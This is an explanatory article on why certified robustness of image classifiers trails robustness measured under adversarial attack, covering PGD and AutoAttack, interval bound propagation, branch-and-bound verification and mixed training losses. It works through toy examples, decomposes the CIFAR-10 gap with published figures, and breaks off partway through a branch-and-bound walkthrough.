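# Why certified robustness lags empirical robustness

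## What do certified and empirical robustness measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Researchers usually test it on image classifiers. A neural network that labels photographs correctly will often mislabel one after a change to its pixels too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

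A network's empirical robustness to such changes is the share of test images on which an attack fails. Its certified robustness is the share for which researchers can prove that no damaging change exists. Certified robustness has stayed well below empirical robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged provable defences "not yet competitive" on photographs with large perturbations. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still describes the gap as "ever-present".

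### The perturbation ball and the worst case

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score, or logit, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. To say what counts as a small change, researchers fix a norm and a perturbation radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice in this literature, every pixel may move by at most ε, independently of the others. The allowed inputs around an image a are

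B(a, ε) = { a′ : |a′ⱼ − aⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j }.

This set is called the perturbation ball, although under ℓ∞ it is a box. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Typical radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the correct label at every point in the ball around that image. Its true robust accuracy is the share of test images where it is robust. Changes outside the ball, such as a rotation, do not count.

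Training needs a quantity that varies smoothly, so it uses a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed robust training as a two-level problem. The inner level finds the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the ball. The outer level adjusts the network's weights to make the average worst-case loss as small as possible. The inner level is the harder one. Most of the networks in question use the ReLU function, ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. Finding the exact worst case for these networks is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

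A two-pixel example is small enough to work by hand. Let the pixels be x and y, and let the classifier choose between "cat" and "dog". The cat score is always 1.2. The dog score is the larger of the two pixels, which a network can compute with a single ReLU neuron:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The image is a cat with both pixels at ½, and ε is ½, so the perturbation ball is the unit square. The dog score ranges from 0 to 1 over that square. It never reaches 1.2, so the classifier is robust at this image. Attacks and verifiers have to reach that answer without getting it directly from the formula.

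### Attacks

An attack searches the ball for a point with a high loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used to test and train networks. PGD starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves each pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats.

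Suppose the search on the two-pixel image starts at (0.7, 0.2) with a step of 0.2. Only x affects the dog score there, so the first step moves it to (0.9, 0.2). The second would move it to (1.1, 0.2), outside the square, so the projection returns it to (1, 0.2). The dog score is now 1 and cannot rise further. The attack has found no error, so the image counts as having survived.

In this case the attack happens to have found the true maximum, but on a real network nobody can tell from the attack alone whether it has. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham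 and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a peak. A small network still labelled a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points, but an exhaustive search of the same ball, with ε = 0.1, found a version that the network classified as a two.

Croce and Hein point to two other weaknesses of PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. On one CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD had no useful direction to follow. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack work again.

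Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test suite. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

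An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. Using different kinds of attack mattered a great deal. On one CIFAR-10 model, the first attack left 89.48% of images correctly classified and the second left none. Networks trained on adversarial examples lost much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, lost three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

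Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers have adopted it widely. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) says that RobustBench, a public leaderboard that then covered more than 120 defences, reports accuracy under AutoAttack, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark. Below, attacked accuracy means the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of this kind.

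### Verifiers

A verifier computes bounds on the network's scores that hold everywhere in the ball. If these bounds show that the correct class always outscores every other class, the image has a certificate. Most work on ℓ∞ perturbations uses verifiers of this type. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing provide other kinds of certificate, which work best under the ℓ2 norm.

The cheapest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. It needs two rules. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If the input intervals have centres μ and radii r, the output intervals have

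centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Gowal and colleagues put the cost of the whole computation at about two ordinary passes through the network.

On the two-pixel image, both pixels have centre ½ and radius ½. The difference x − y then has centre 0 and radius 1, so its interval is [−1, 1]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 1]. Adding y, which also lies in [0, 1], gives [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. IBP overestimates the range because it does not track how its intervals depend on one another. A sum of 2 would need both y = 1 and x − y = 1, but inside the square x − y can equal 1 only when y is 0. Since 2 is more than 1.2, IBP cannot certify the image, even though the classifier is robust there.

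The same thing happens with less contrived numbers. In a small two-class network from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), the wrong class always trails by at least 0.3, but the interval bound allows it to lead by 0.6. The paper also reports that most linear and convolutional layers in the networks measured widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, so early errors can grow very large. IBP is sometimes exact, though. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1, where IBP returns the true range, [0, 2], because each input appears only once in the formula and there is no dependence between terms to lose. Since the looseness of the bound depends on the network, it can make sense to train a network with the bound in mind.

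Tighter verifiers keep more of the dependence between neurons. The triangle relaxation replaces each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph. For a neuron whose input v can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, known as an unstable neuron, the output must satisfy

ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, and ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper limit is (v + 1)/2. With v = x − y, the dog score is at most y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2. This is largest at x = y = 1, where it equals 3/2. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives this calculation and proves that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) can remove the error entirely. The bound of 3/2 is tighter than IBP's bound of 2 but still above the cat score of 1.2. If the cat score were 1.6, the triangle relaxation would certify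 the image but IBP would not.

IBP and the triangle relaxation are incomplete verifiers, so they can miss a proof that exists. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. The leading approach is branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) presents as a common framework for earlier methods. It first computes a bound that takes little compute. If that bound doesn't settle the problem, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, discarding the cases this settles and splitting the rest again. If an attack finds a real error along the way, the search ends with a counterexample.

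For the two-pixel image, splitting the ReLU once is enough. Where x ≥ y, the ReLU passes its input on, and the dog score is x. Where x ≤ y, the ReLU outputs zero, and the dog score is y. The score can't exceed 1 in either case, so the image is certified. Splitting the input square instead is slower, because a uniform grid needs at least six by six cells before IBP can certify every one. Dividing up the input is impractical for a real image with thousands of pixels, so Bunel and colleagues developed a fast rule for choosing which ReLU to split next. But each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ.

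Verifiers therefore run with a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of the field's annual competition. A tool earned ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got none for running out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The branch-and-bound program α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools.

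### How the two accuracies bracket the truth

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example in its ball. Every image that a sound verifier certifies is thus truly robust, and a truly robust image survives every attack. Counting images on the same test set gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

A better attack can only lower empirical robust accuracy, and a better verifier or a longer time limit can only raise certified accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between the two and is the only one of the three that depends on the network alone. The gap between empirical and certified accuracy consists of undecided images, for which the attack finds no error and the verifier finds no proof. The two-pixel cat is undecided when PGD is the attack and IBP is the verifier, but branch and bound certifies it.

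For some networks the certified and empirical figures are very close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that was trained to be provably robust, with an originally reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and the network's certified accuracy was 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the original attack overstated it by at least 2.4 points.

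How to count undecided inputs is a matter of convention. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a looser method if the solver ran out of time, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Under this cautious convention, a low certified accuracy may reflect a weak network or a weak verifier.

A proof of robustness may not hold exactly for the network as it runs, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can appear or disappear depending on the software that evaluates it. They fixed one reference set-up to make the competition's results reproducible, but say this does not settle such borderline cases in general. The problem applies to scores that almost tie and seems far too small to explain a gap of many percentage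 points.

### Three training losses

The same bracket appears in training. Training methods can't compute the worst-case loss for a large network at every step, so they use a computable substitute.

Adversarial training uses the loss at the point x_adv that an attack such as PGD returns:

adversarial loss = loss(scores at x_adv).

That point lies in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the worst case. The adversarial loss is a lower bound.

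Certified training, in its original form, uses the bounds from a verifier. With IBP, the correct class takes the lowest score that its interval allows and every other class takes the highest:

IBP loss = loss(lowest score for the correct class, highest scores for the rest).

Cross-entropy rises when the correct class's logit falls or another class's logit rises. The IBP loss uses the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the others, so it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball. Minimizing it pushes the network towards weights for which interval bounds are tight, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy considerably.

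The most successful recent methods use a mixed loss:

mixed loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss, with α between 0 and 1.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) call this formula MTL-IBP in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They define a wider class of "expressive" losses, which move continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as one parameter goes from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues' SABR also belongs to this class. It runs IBP on a small box around an adversarial example instead of on the whole ball.

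The mixed loss and the worst-case loss both lie between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, and either can be the larger. In the two-pixel example, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(dog − cat)). The worst-case loss, with a dog score of 1, is about 0.60, and the IBP loss, with a dog score of 2, is about 1.17. If a weak attack stays at its starting point, where the dog score is 0.7, the adversarial loss is about 0.47. The mixed loss is then 0.54 with α = 0.1, which is below the worst case, and 0.82 with α = 0.5, which is above it. The mixed loss is not an upper bound when 1 − α times the adversarial loss's shortfall from the worst case exceeds α times the IBP loss's overshoot. SABR's loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound either, because its small box leaves most of the ball uncovered. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*,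 describe such losses as "unsound but favourable".

Giving up the bound during training does not invalidate the certificate, because a verifier computes new, sound bounds for the trained network, whatever loss produced its weights. The training loss does affect how often the verifier succeeds. The verifier can also be much stronger than IBP, because it runs once per test image and not at every training step. De Palma and colleagues use branch and bound, which lets them keep the share of IBP in the loss small when the radius is small. On CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs for MTL-IBP came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, compared with about 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

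How closely the mixed loss matches the worst-case loss does not seem to matter much. De Palma and colleagues compared the training losses with a tight branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss. The models that best balanced ordinary and robust performance tended to come from losses that overestimated the worst case at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

The training loss greatly affects what a verifier can later prove. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, with each of the three losses on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They attacked the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack, and the other two with both PGD and a branch-and-bound attack.

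| Training loss | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| Mixed (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The zero in the first row is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. The result depends on the verifier as much as on the network, whose true robust accuracy could in principle be almost anywhere below 72.41%. For the IBP network, the certified and empirical figures differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so its lower score under attack is a real loss of robustness.

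## How large is the gap, and what is it made of?

In the largest section of the RobustBench leaderboard, which covers CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 73.71%. The best certified accuracy in recent comparisons is 40.39%, which leaves a gap of about 33 percentage points. Among ReLU networks, which most certified training uses, the best certified accuracy is 35.84% and the gap is about 38 points.

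The accuracy under attack comes from a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000. It led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this section of the leaderboard, none published after 2024. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

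The certified figure of 40.39% comes from SortNet, a Lipschitz network. The 35.84% comes from a CNN7 that Melis and colleagues trained with a variant of the mixed loss, and three runs of their method averaged 35.78%. Existing methods may be able to do slightly better than such figures. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched the settings of published methods more systematically, and for most methods they found settings that beat the published results on both ordinary and certified accuracy.

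The gap is also wide on unaltered test images. SortNet labels 54.84% of them correctly, a smaller share than the leading RobustBench model gets right under attack.

### Three parts of the gap

The two ends of this comparison are very different networks. One is far larger than the other and has trained on thousands of times more images, so the raw gap says little about what certification itself costs. Two intermediate measurements help. Let B be the best attacked model, g an adversarially trained CNN7, and f a CNN7 from certified training. Then

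attacked(B) − certified(f) = [attacked(B) − attacked(g)] + [attacked(g) − attacked(f)] + [attacked(f) − certified(f)].

The added terms cancel, so the equation holds for any choice of networks. B and g are both adversarially trained and differ mainly in size and training data, so the first bracket measures the effect of scale and data. The networks g and f have the same architecture and training set but different training losses, so the second bracket measures the robustness lost by using certified training. The last bracket compares two figures for the same network f and measures how many of its inputs are undecided.

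De Palma provides a suitable pair of CNN7s. The method, CC-Dist, first trains a network adversarially (the teacher), then trains a second network (the student) on a mixed loss while pushing its internal features towards the teacher's. The teacher serves as g and the student as f. At 8/255 the teacher's attacked accuracy is 41.62%. The student averages 36.40% attacked and 35.05% certified. With RobustBench's 73.71% for B, the split is

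38.66 = 32.09 (scale and data) + 5.22 (robustness lost) + 1.35 (undecided).

Neither De Palma nor RobustBench publishes this split, which follows from subtracting their figures. About five-sixths of the headline gap is scale and data.

A perfect verifier could add at most 1.35 points to the certified accuracy of f, because attacks already succeed on the remaining inputs. Verification is still more than a minor difficulty. Researchers accept f, the weaker network, because verifiers can handle it. A perfect verifier might certify B at anything up to 73.71%, and researchers would then have no need for f.

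### Scale and data

De Palma's teacher, at 41.62%, would rank 83rd on the leaderboard, just ahead of a much larger WideResNet from 2019. The entries above it give a rough idea of where the other 32 points come from. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Network | Added training images | Attacked accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
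| CNN7 (teacher) | none | 41.62% | |
| ResNet-18 | none | 52.48% | 10.86 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% | 6.02 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% | 4.88 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% | 2.72 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, better generator | 70.69% | 4.59 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% | 3.02 |

Most of these steps change more than one thing. The largest, from CNN7 to ResNet-18, combines a better architecture with a better training recipe. The three networks trained on 100 million synthetic images are easier to compare because they all come from one paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The largest of them scores 7.6 points higher than the smallest.

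The leaderboard has several versions of WideResNet-70-16 trained on different amounts of data. One from 2020 reaches 57.14% with no added images. Later versions reach 64.20% with 1 million synthetic images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better image generator. Training recipes also improved over those years, so the data may not account for the whole 13.6-point rise. The quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number.

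Whether these 32 points belong to the lag of certified robustness depends on whether certified training could benefit from the same resources. The headline comparison is uneven if it could, but if it can't, that inability is a large part of what needs explaining. De Palma ran one small experiment that bears on this, using TinyImageNet (64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes). A PreActResNet-18 teacher had 39.98% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 36.07% for a CNN7 teacher, but its student had lower certified accuracy, 26.09% against 27.40%. This evidence is weak because the larger teacher trained for only 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100. The student was also a CNN7 in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger student could do.

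### The gap on matched networks

The other two parts are easier to measure because measuring them requires only two networks of the same design. De Palma tested on four benchmarks, including ImageNet64, which has 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Melis and colleagues also trained a certified student from an adversarially trained teacher, using a different distillation loss. The last two columns of the table below are calculated by subtraction.

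| Benchmark, radius | Study | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified | Lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | De Palma | 73.26% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 2.64 | 6.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | De Palma | 41.62% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 5.22 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 5.30 | 0.85 |
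| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | De Palma | 34.17% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 1.87 | 4.69 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | De Palma | 25.34% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 6.99 | 4.23 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Melis and colleagues | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | −0.81 | 0.66 |

With architecture and data held equal, the gap on photographs shrinks to between 5 and 11 points. That is still large where accuracy is low, as on ImageNet64, where the student's certified accuracy is only a little over half the teacher's accuracy under attack. On MNIST the gap nearly disappears, and at a radius of 0.3 it reverses. Verifiers can prove the student robust on 93.98% of images there, slightly more than the 93.83% the teacher classifies correctly under attack.

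The balance between the two parts changes with the radius. In De Palma's results for CIFAR-10, the undecided share is more than twice as large as lost robustness at 2/255, but at 8/255 lost robustness is almost four times as large as the undecided share. Much of this change is probably due to the weight α on the IBP bounds, which is 0.01 at the smaller radius and 0.5 at the larger one. A heavier weight makes a network easier to verify but less robust under attack, so the undecided share shrinks and lost robustness grows.

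The split is therefore partly a choice. When Mao and colleagues trained on the IBP loss alone, they had almost no undecided inputs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but by the same subtraction they lost about 16 points of robustness. Melis and colleagues went the other way on TinyImageNet, lowering α through eight values. Ordinary and attacked accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply as the verifier could decide fewer images. For this reason, Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods at one setting each. They found that SABR generally does best when high ordinary accuracy is the priority and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy is, so a ranking can depend on which point of the trade-off a paper reports.

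The share of undecided inputs also depends on details that hardly affect accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues retrained De Palma's method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in their own software. The retrained model's accuracy under attack was 69.97%, close to De Palma's 70.62%, but its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, compared with 64.43%. This left 10.2% of inputs undecided instead of 6.2%. Melis and colleagues used the same values for the most important settings and think the main remaining difference is the teacher. The two studies also used different verifiers and time limits.

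Run-to-run variation makes the "lost" column only slightly less reliable. De Palma's student figures are averages of six runs, while the teacher figures come from single runs. Using only the student run that matches each teacher changes no entry by more than half a point.

The choice of teacher matters far more. Melis and colleagues compared four adversarially trained CNN7s at 8/255, whose accuracies under attack ranged from 35.93% to 42.55%. The lowest came from 240 epochs of ordinary PGD training, and the highest came from a 30-epoch schedule with a different optimiser. The long schedule may have caused robust overfitting, in which robustness falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The student they trained from the weakest teacher reached 35.95%, slightly more than the teacher. With that pair as g and f, no robustness would be lost, and those points would count as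 scale and data.

The loss of about 5 points at 8/255 thus assumes a well-trained g. That estimate could also be too low, because De Palma chose the teachers that produced the best students, and those teachers may not be the most robust CNN7s available. De Palma also tuned on the test images, as most papers in this field do, which may slightly inflate the students' results.

### The cost on unaltered images

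Certified training reduces ordinary accuracy more than accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary accuracy falls from 78.16% for De Palma's teacher to 55.18% for the student, a drop of 23 points, while accuracy under attack falls by 5.2 points. Melis and colleagues report a similar drop in ordinary accuracy, from 73.55% to 53.69%. In De Palma's other experiments, ordinary accuracy falls by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3.3 on TinyImageNet and 11.7 on ImageNet64.

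The teacher classifies 78.16% of the test images correctly, but only 41.62% under attack, so it gets 36.5% right only when they are not attacked. For the student, this fragile share is 18.8%. The smaller fragile share accounts for nearly 18 of the 23 points the student loses, and a smaller share that survives attack accounts for about 5. A larger fraction of the student's correct answers survive an attack (66%, compared with 53% of the teacher's), but users who never face an attacker still lose the full 23 points of accuracy.

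Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, a loss that robustness papers rarely state. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 robust models in this section of RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images, or 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match. The leading model does well, with 93.68% accuracy on these images. The student's accuracy is 38.5 points lower, almost the same as the headline gap in robustness.

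Ordinary accuracy also caps certified accuracy. The perturbation ball includes the unaltered image, so a network can only have a certificate for an image it already labels correctly. To match the leading model's 73.71%, a certified network would need at least that much ordinary accuracy, but none of the certified networks De Palma lists at this radius reaches 56%.

### What verifiers can prove about the teachers

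The teachers are more accurate and withstand more attacks, so the obvious alternative is to verify them directly. De Palma tried this on the first 500 test images of each benchmark, running branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image.

| Benchmark, radius | Teacher, certified | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.4% | 32.6% |
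| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

The 1.2% figure is six images. Nearly every CIFAR-10 image on which a teacher withstands AutoAttack is therefore undecided, probably because branch and bound has too many unstable neurons to split. At 8/255, certified training reduces the share of undecided images from about 42% to little more than 1%, and the resulting network is proved robust on 35% of images.

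TinyImageNet is the exception, with 87 certified images for the teacher. The small radius can't fully explain this, because the ImageNet64 teacher has no certified images at the same radius. De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher was trained with a penalty on weight size ten times as strong as the ImageNet64 teacher's. That may have made it easier to verify, but the two teachers also differ in dataset and length of training.

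The first 500 images are not always a representative sample. On ImageNet64, the student certifies 5.6% of them but 13.96% of all 50,000 test images. This difference is much too large to be chance, which suggests that the images are not in random order. On TinyImageNet, the student instead certifies more of the first 500 (32.6%) than of the full set (27.88%). The teacher's figures are therefore best compared with the student's on the same 500 images.

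Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of "≈ 0" for all their teachers, including the one for TinyImageNet. They tested only ten images for each figure, as Mao and colleagues did for their adversarially trained network, which also scored zero. A network with a true certified accuracy of 17.4% would score zero on ten random images about 15% of the time, so the TinyImageNet result doesn't contradict De Palma's. The teachers also differ because De Palma started them from weights chosen to keep interval bounds small, whereas Melis and colleagues used a standard starting point. For CIFAR-10, both studies found that verifiers can prove almost nothing, and De Palma's result is much stronger evidence because it uses 500 images.

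### Missed proofs and missed attacks

It is tempting to treat every undecided image as a failure of the verifier. But the attack may have failed instead, by missing an adversarial example that exists. In terms of accuracies,

attacked − certified = (attacked − true) + (true − certified).

Only the left-hand side is measurable. Some of the 6.2 undecided points in De Palma's results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 may be missed attacks.

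Weak attacks have misled researchers many times. RobustBench's maintainers set up the leaderboard because, after more than 3,000 papers, it was still unclear which defences worked and which only seemed to. The four published defences now at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 list have accuracies under attack of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and zero, although each labels around 90% of unaltered images correctly. Less thorough testing can also raise a score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images, left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and reported accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard.

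AutoAttack itself can overstate robustness. The paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence, so that new defences do not simply adapt to AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained as the "best known" figure. For 16 of the 98 robust models it is below the AutoAttack figure, and for five of them by more than a third of a point:

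- A WideResNet with a neural-ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The stronger attack reused adversarial examples made for the ordinary network on which the authors had built the defence.
- MeanSparse, an operator that its authors added to two finished networks, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% on one and from 72.08% to 68.94% on the other.
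- MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, fell from 70.08% to 69.71%.
- k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The MeanSparse result directly affects the headline gap. Under AutoAttack alone, the operator appeared to improve the WideResNet-94-16 by 1.6 points, but the best-known figure puts the modified network 0.6 points below the original. Bunzel still names the modified network as the most robust model, at 75.28%. If someone had run a verifier on the neural-ODE network before the stronger attack appeared, vulnerable images accounting for seven points of accuracy would have looked like robust images that the verifier had failed to certify.

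Missed attacks would also change what "robustness lost" means. At 8/255 the student's true robust accuracy lies between about 35.05% and 36.40%, but the teacher's could in principle lie almost anywhere between zero and 41.62%. If AutoAttack overstated the teacher's robustness by seven points, the student would be the more robust network, and certified training would not have reduced true robustness.

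An error of that size seems unlikely for these networks. Four of the five models with large drops contain an unusual component that can hinder gradient-based attacks, and the fifth, MixedNUTS, is a mixture of two networks. The other 11 are adversarially trained residual networks, which are much closer to De Palma's teachers, and stronger attacks lowered their accuracy by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack also does well where it can be checked against proofs. One small network on the leaderboard, trained for certification, has 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so the attack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.4% of the images.

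Neither comparison is conclusive. The stronger attacks on those 11 models also follow gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack. A network that is easy to verify may also be easy to attack reliably. The most likely explanation is still that most of the undecided images on adversarially trained networks are robust but lack a proof. Confirming this would take a verifier that works on those networks.

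## Why do verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks?

A ReLU neuron either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). If every neuron kept the same state throughout the perturbation ball, the network would be a single affine function on the ball, and finding its worst point would be easy. In practice some neurons switch, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives a different affine function on its own region of the ball. A proof of robustness has to cover all of these regions, and their number can double with every neuron that switches.

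No known method always avoids this growth. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-complete. Strictly, NP-completeness applies to the search for an adversarial example. Computing a network's exact robustness is coNP-hard, as *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) notes. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network once, but there is no known way to write an equally short proof of robustness for every robust network. Early solvers were slow even on tiny networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of them, Reluplex, could take several hours on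 a single input to a network with 300 neurons.

These hardness results describe the worst case, and certified training produces networks that are far easier to verify. Worst-case hardness therefore can't explain why verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks in particular. Those failures have more to do with how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds are.

A verifier begins by bounding the input of every neuron over the ball. If the lower bound is at least zero, the neuron is always on, and if the upper bound is at most zero, it is always off. Only an unstable neuron, whose bounds lie on both sides of zero, needs two cases. Loose bounds add work because they can make a stable neuron look unstable. Xiao and colleagues measured this on a small MNIST network by comparing interval arithmetic with an exact verifier's tighter bounds. Both methods gave 61 unstable neurons in the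 first layer, and their counts differed by less than 2% in the second. In the third layer, interval arithmetic gave 70 and the exact verifier gave 32.

### Branch and bound on a small network

The two-pixel classifier extends to an image with three pixels, x, y and z. Each pixel is again ½, and ε is ½. The cat score is still 1.2, and the dog score is now the largest of the three pixels. Two ReLU neurons in successive layers compute it:

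m = y + ReLU(x − y)

dog score = z + ReLU(m − z).

The dog score never exceeds 1, so the classifier is robust. Both neurons are unstable, since x − y and m − z can each be negative or positive.

The triangle relaxation allows m to reach 3/2, as it did with two pixels. The second neuron's input, m − z, then appears to range from −1 to 3/2, although it never exceeds 1. The relaxation limits that neuron's output to at most 0.6(m − z + 1), so the dog score is at most 0.6m + 0.4z + 0.6. With m = 3/2 and z = 1, this bound is 1.9. The error has grown from 0.5 after one neuron to 0.9 after two.

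A bound of 1.9 does not settle the image, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it starts with the second neuron:

1. The whole problem has a bound of 1.9, which is undecided.
2. With the second neuron off, the dog score is z, which is at most 1. This case is certified.
3. With the second neuron on, the dog score is m, which the relaxation bounds by 3/2. This case is undecided.
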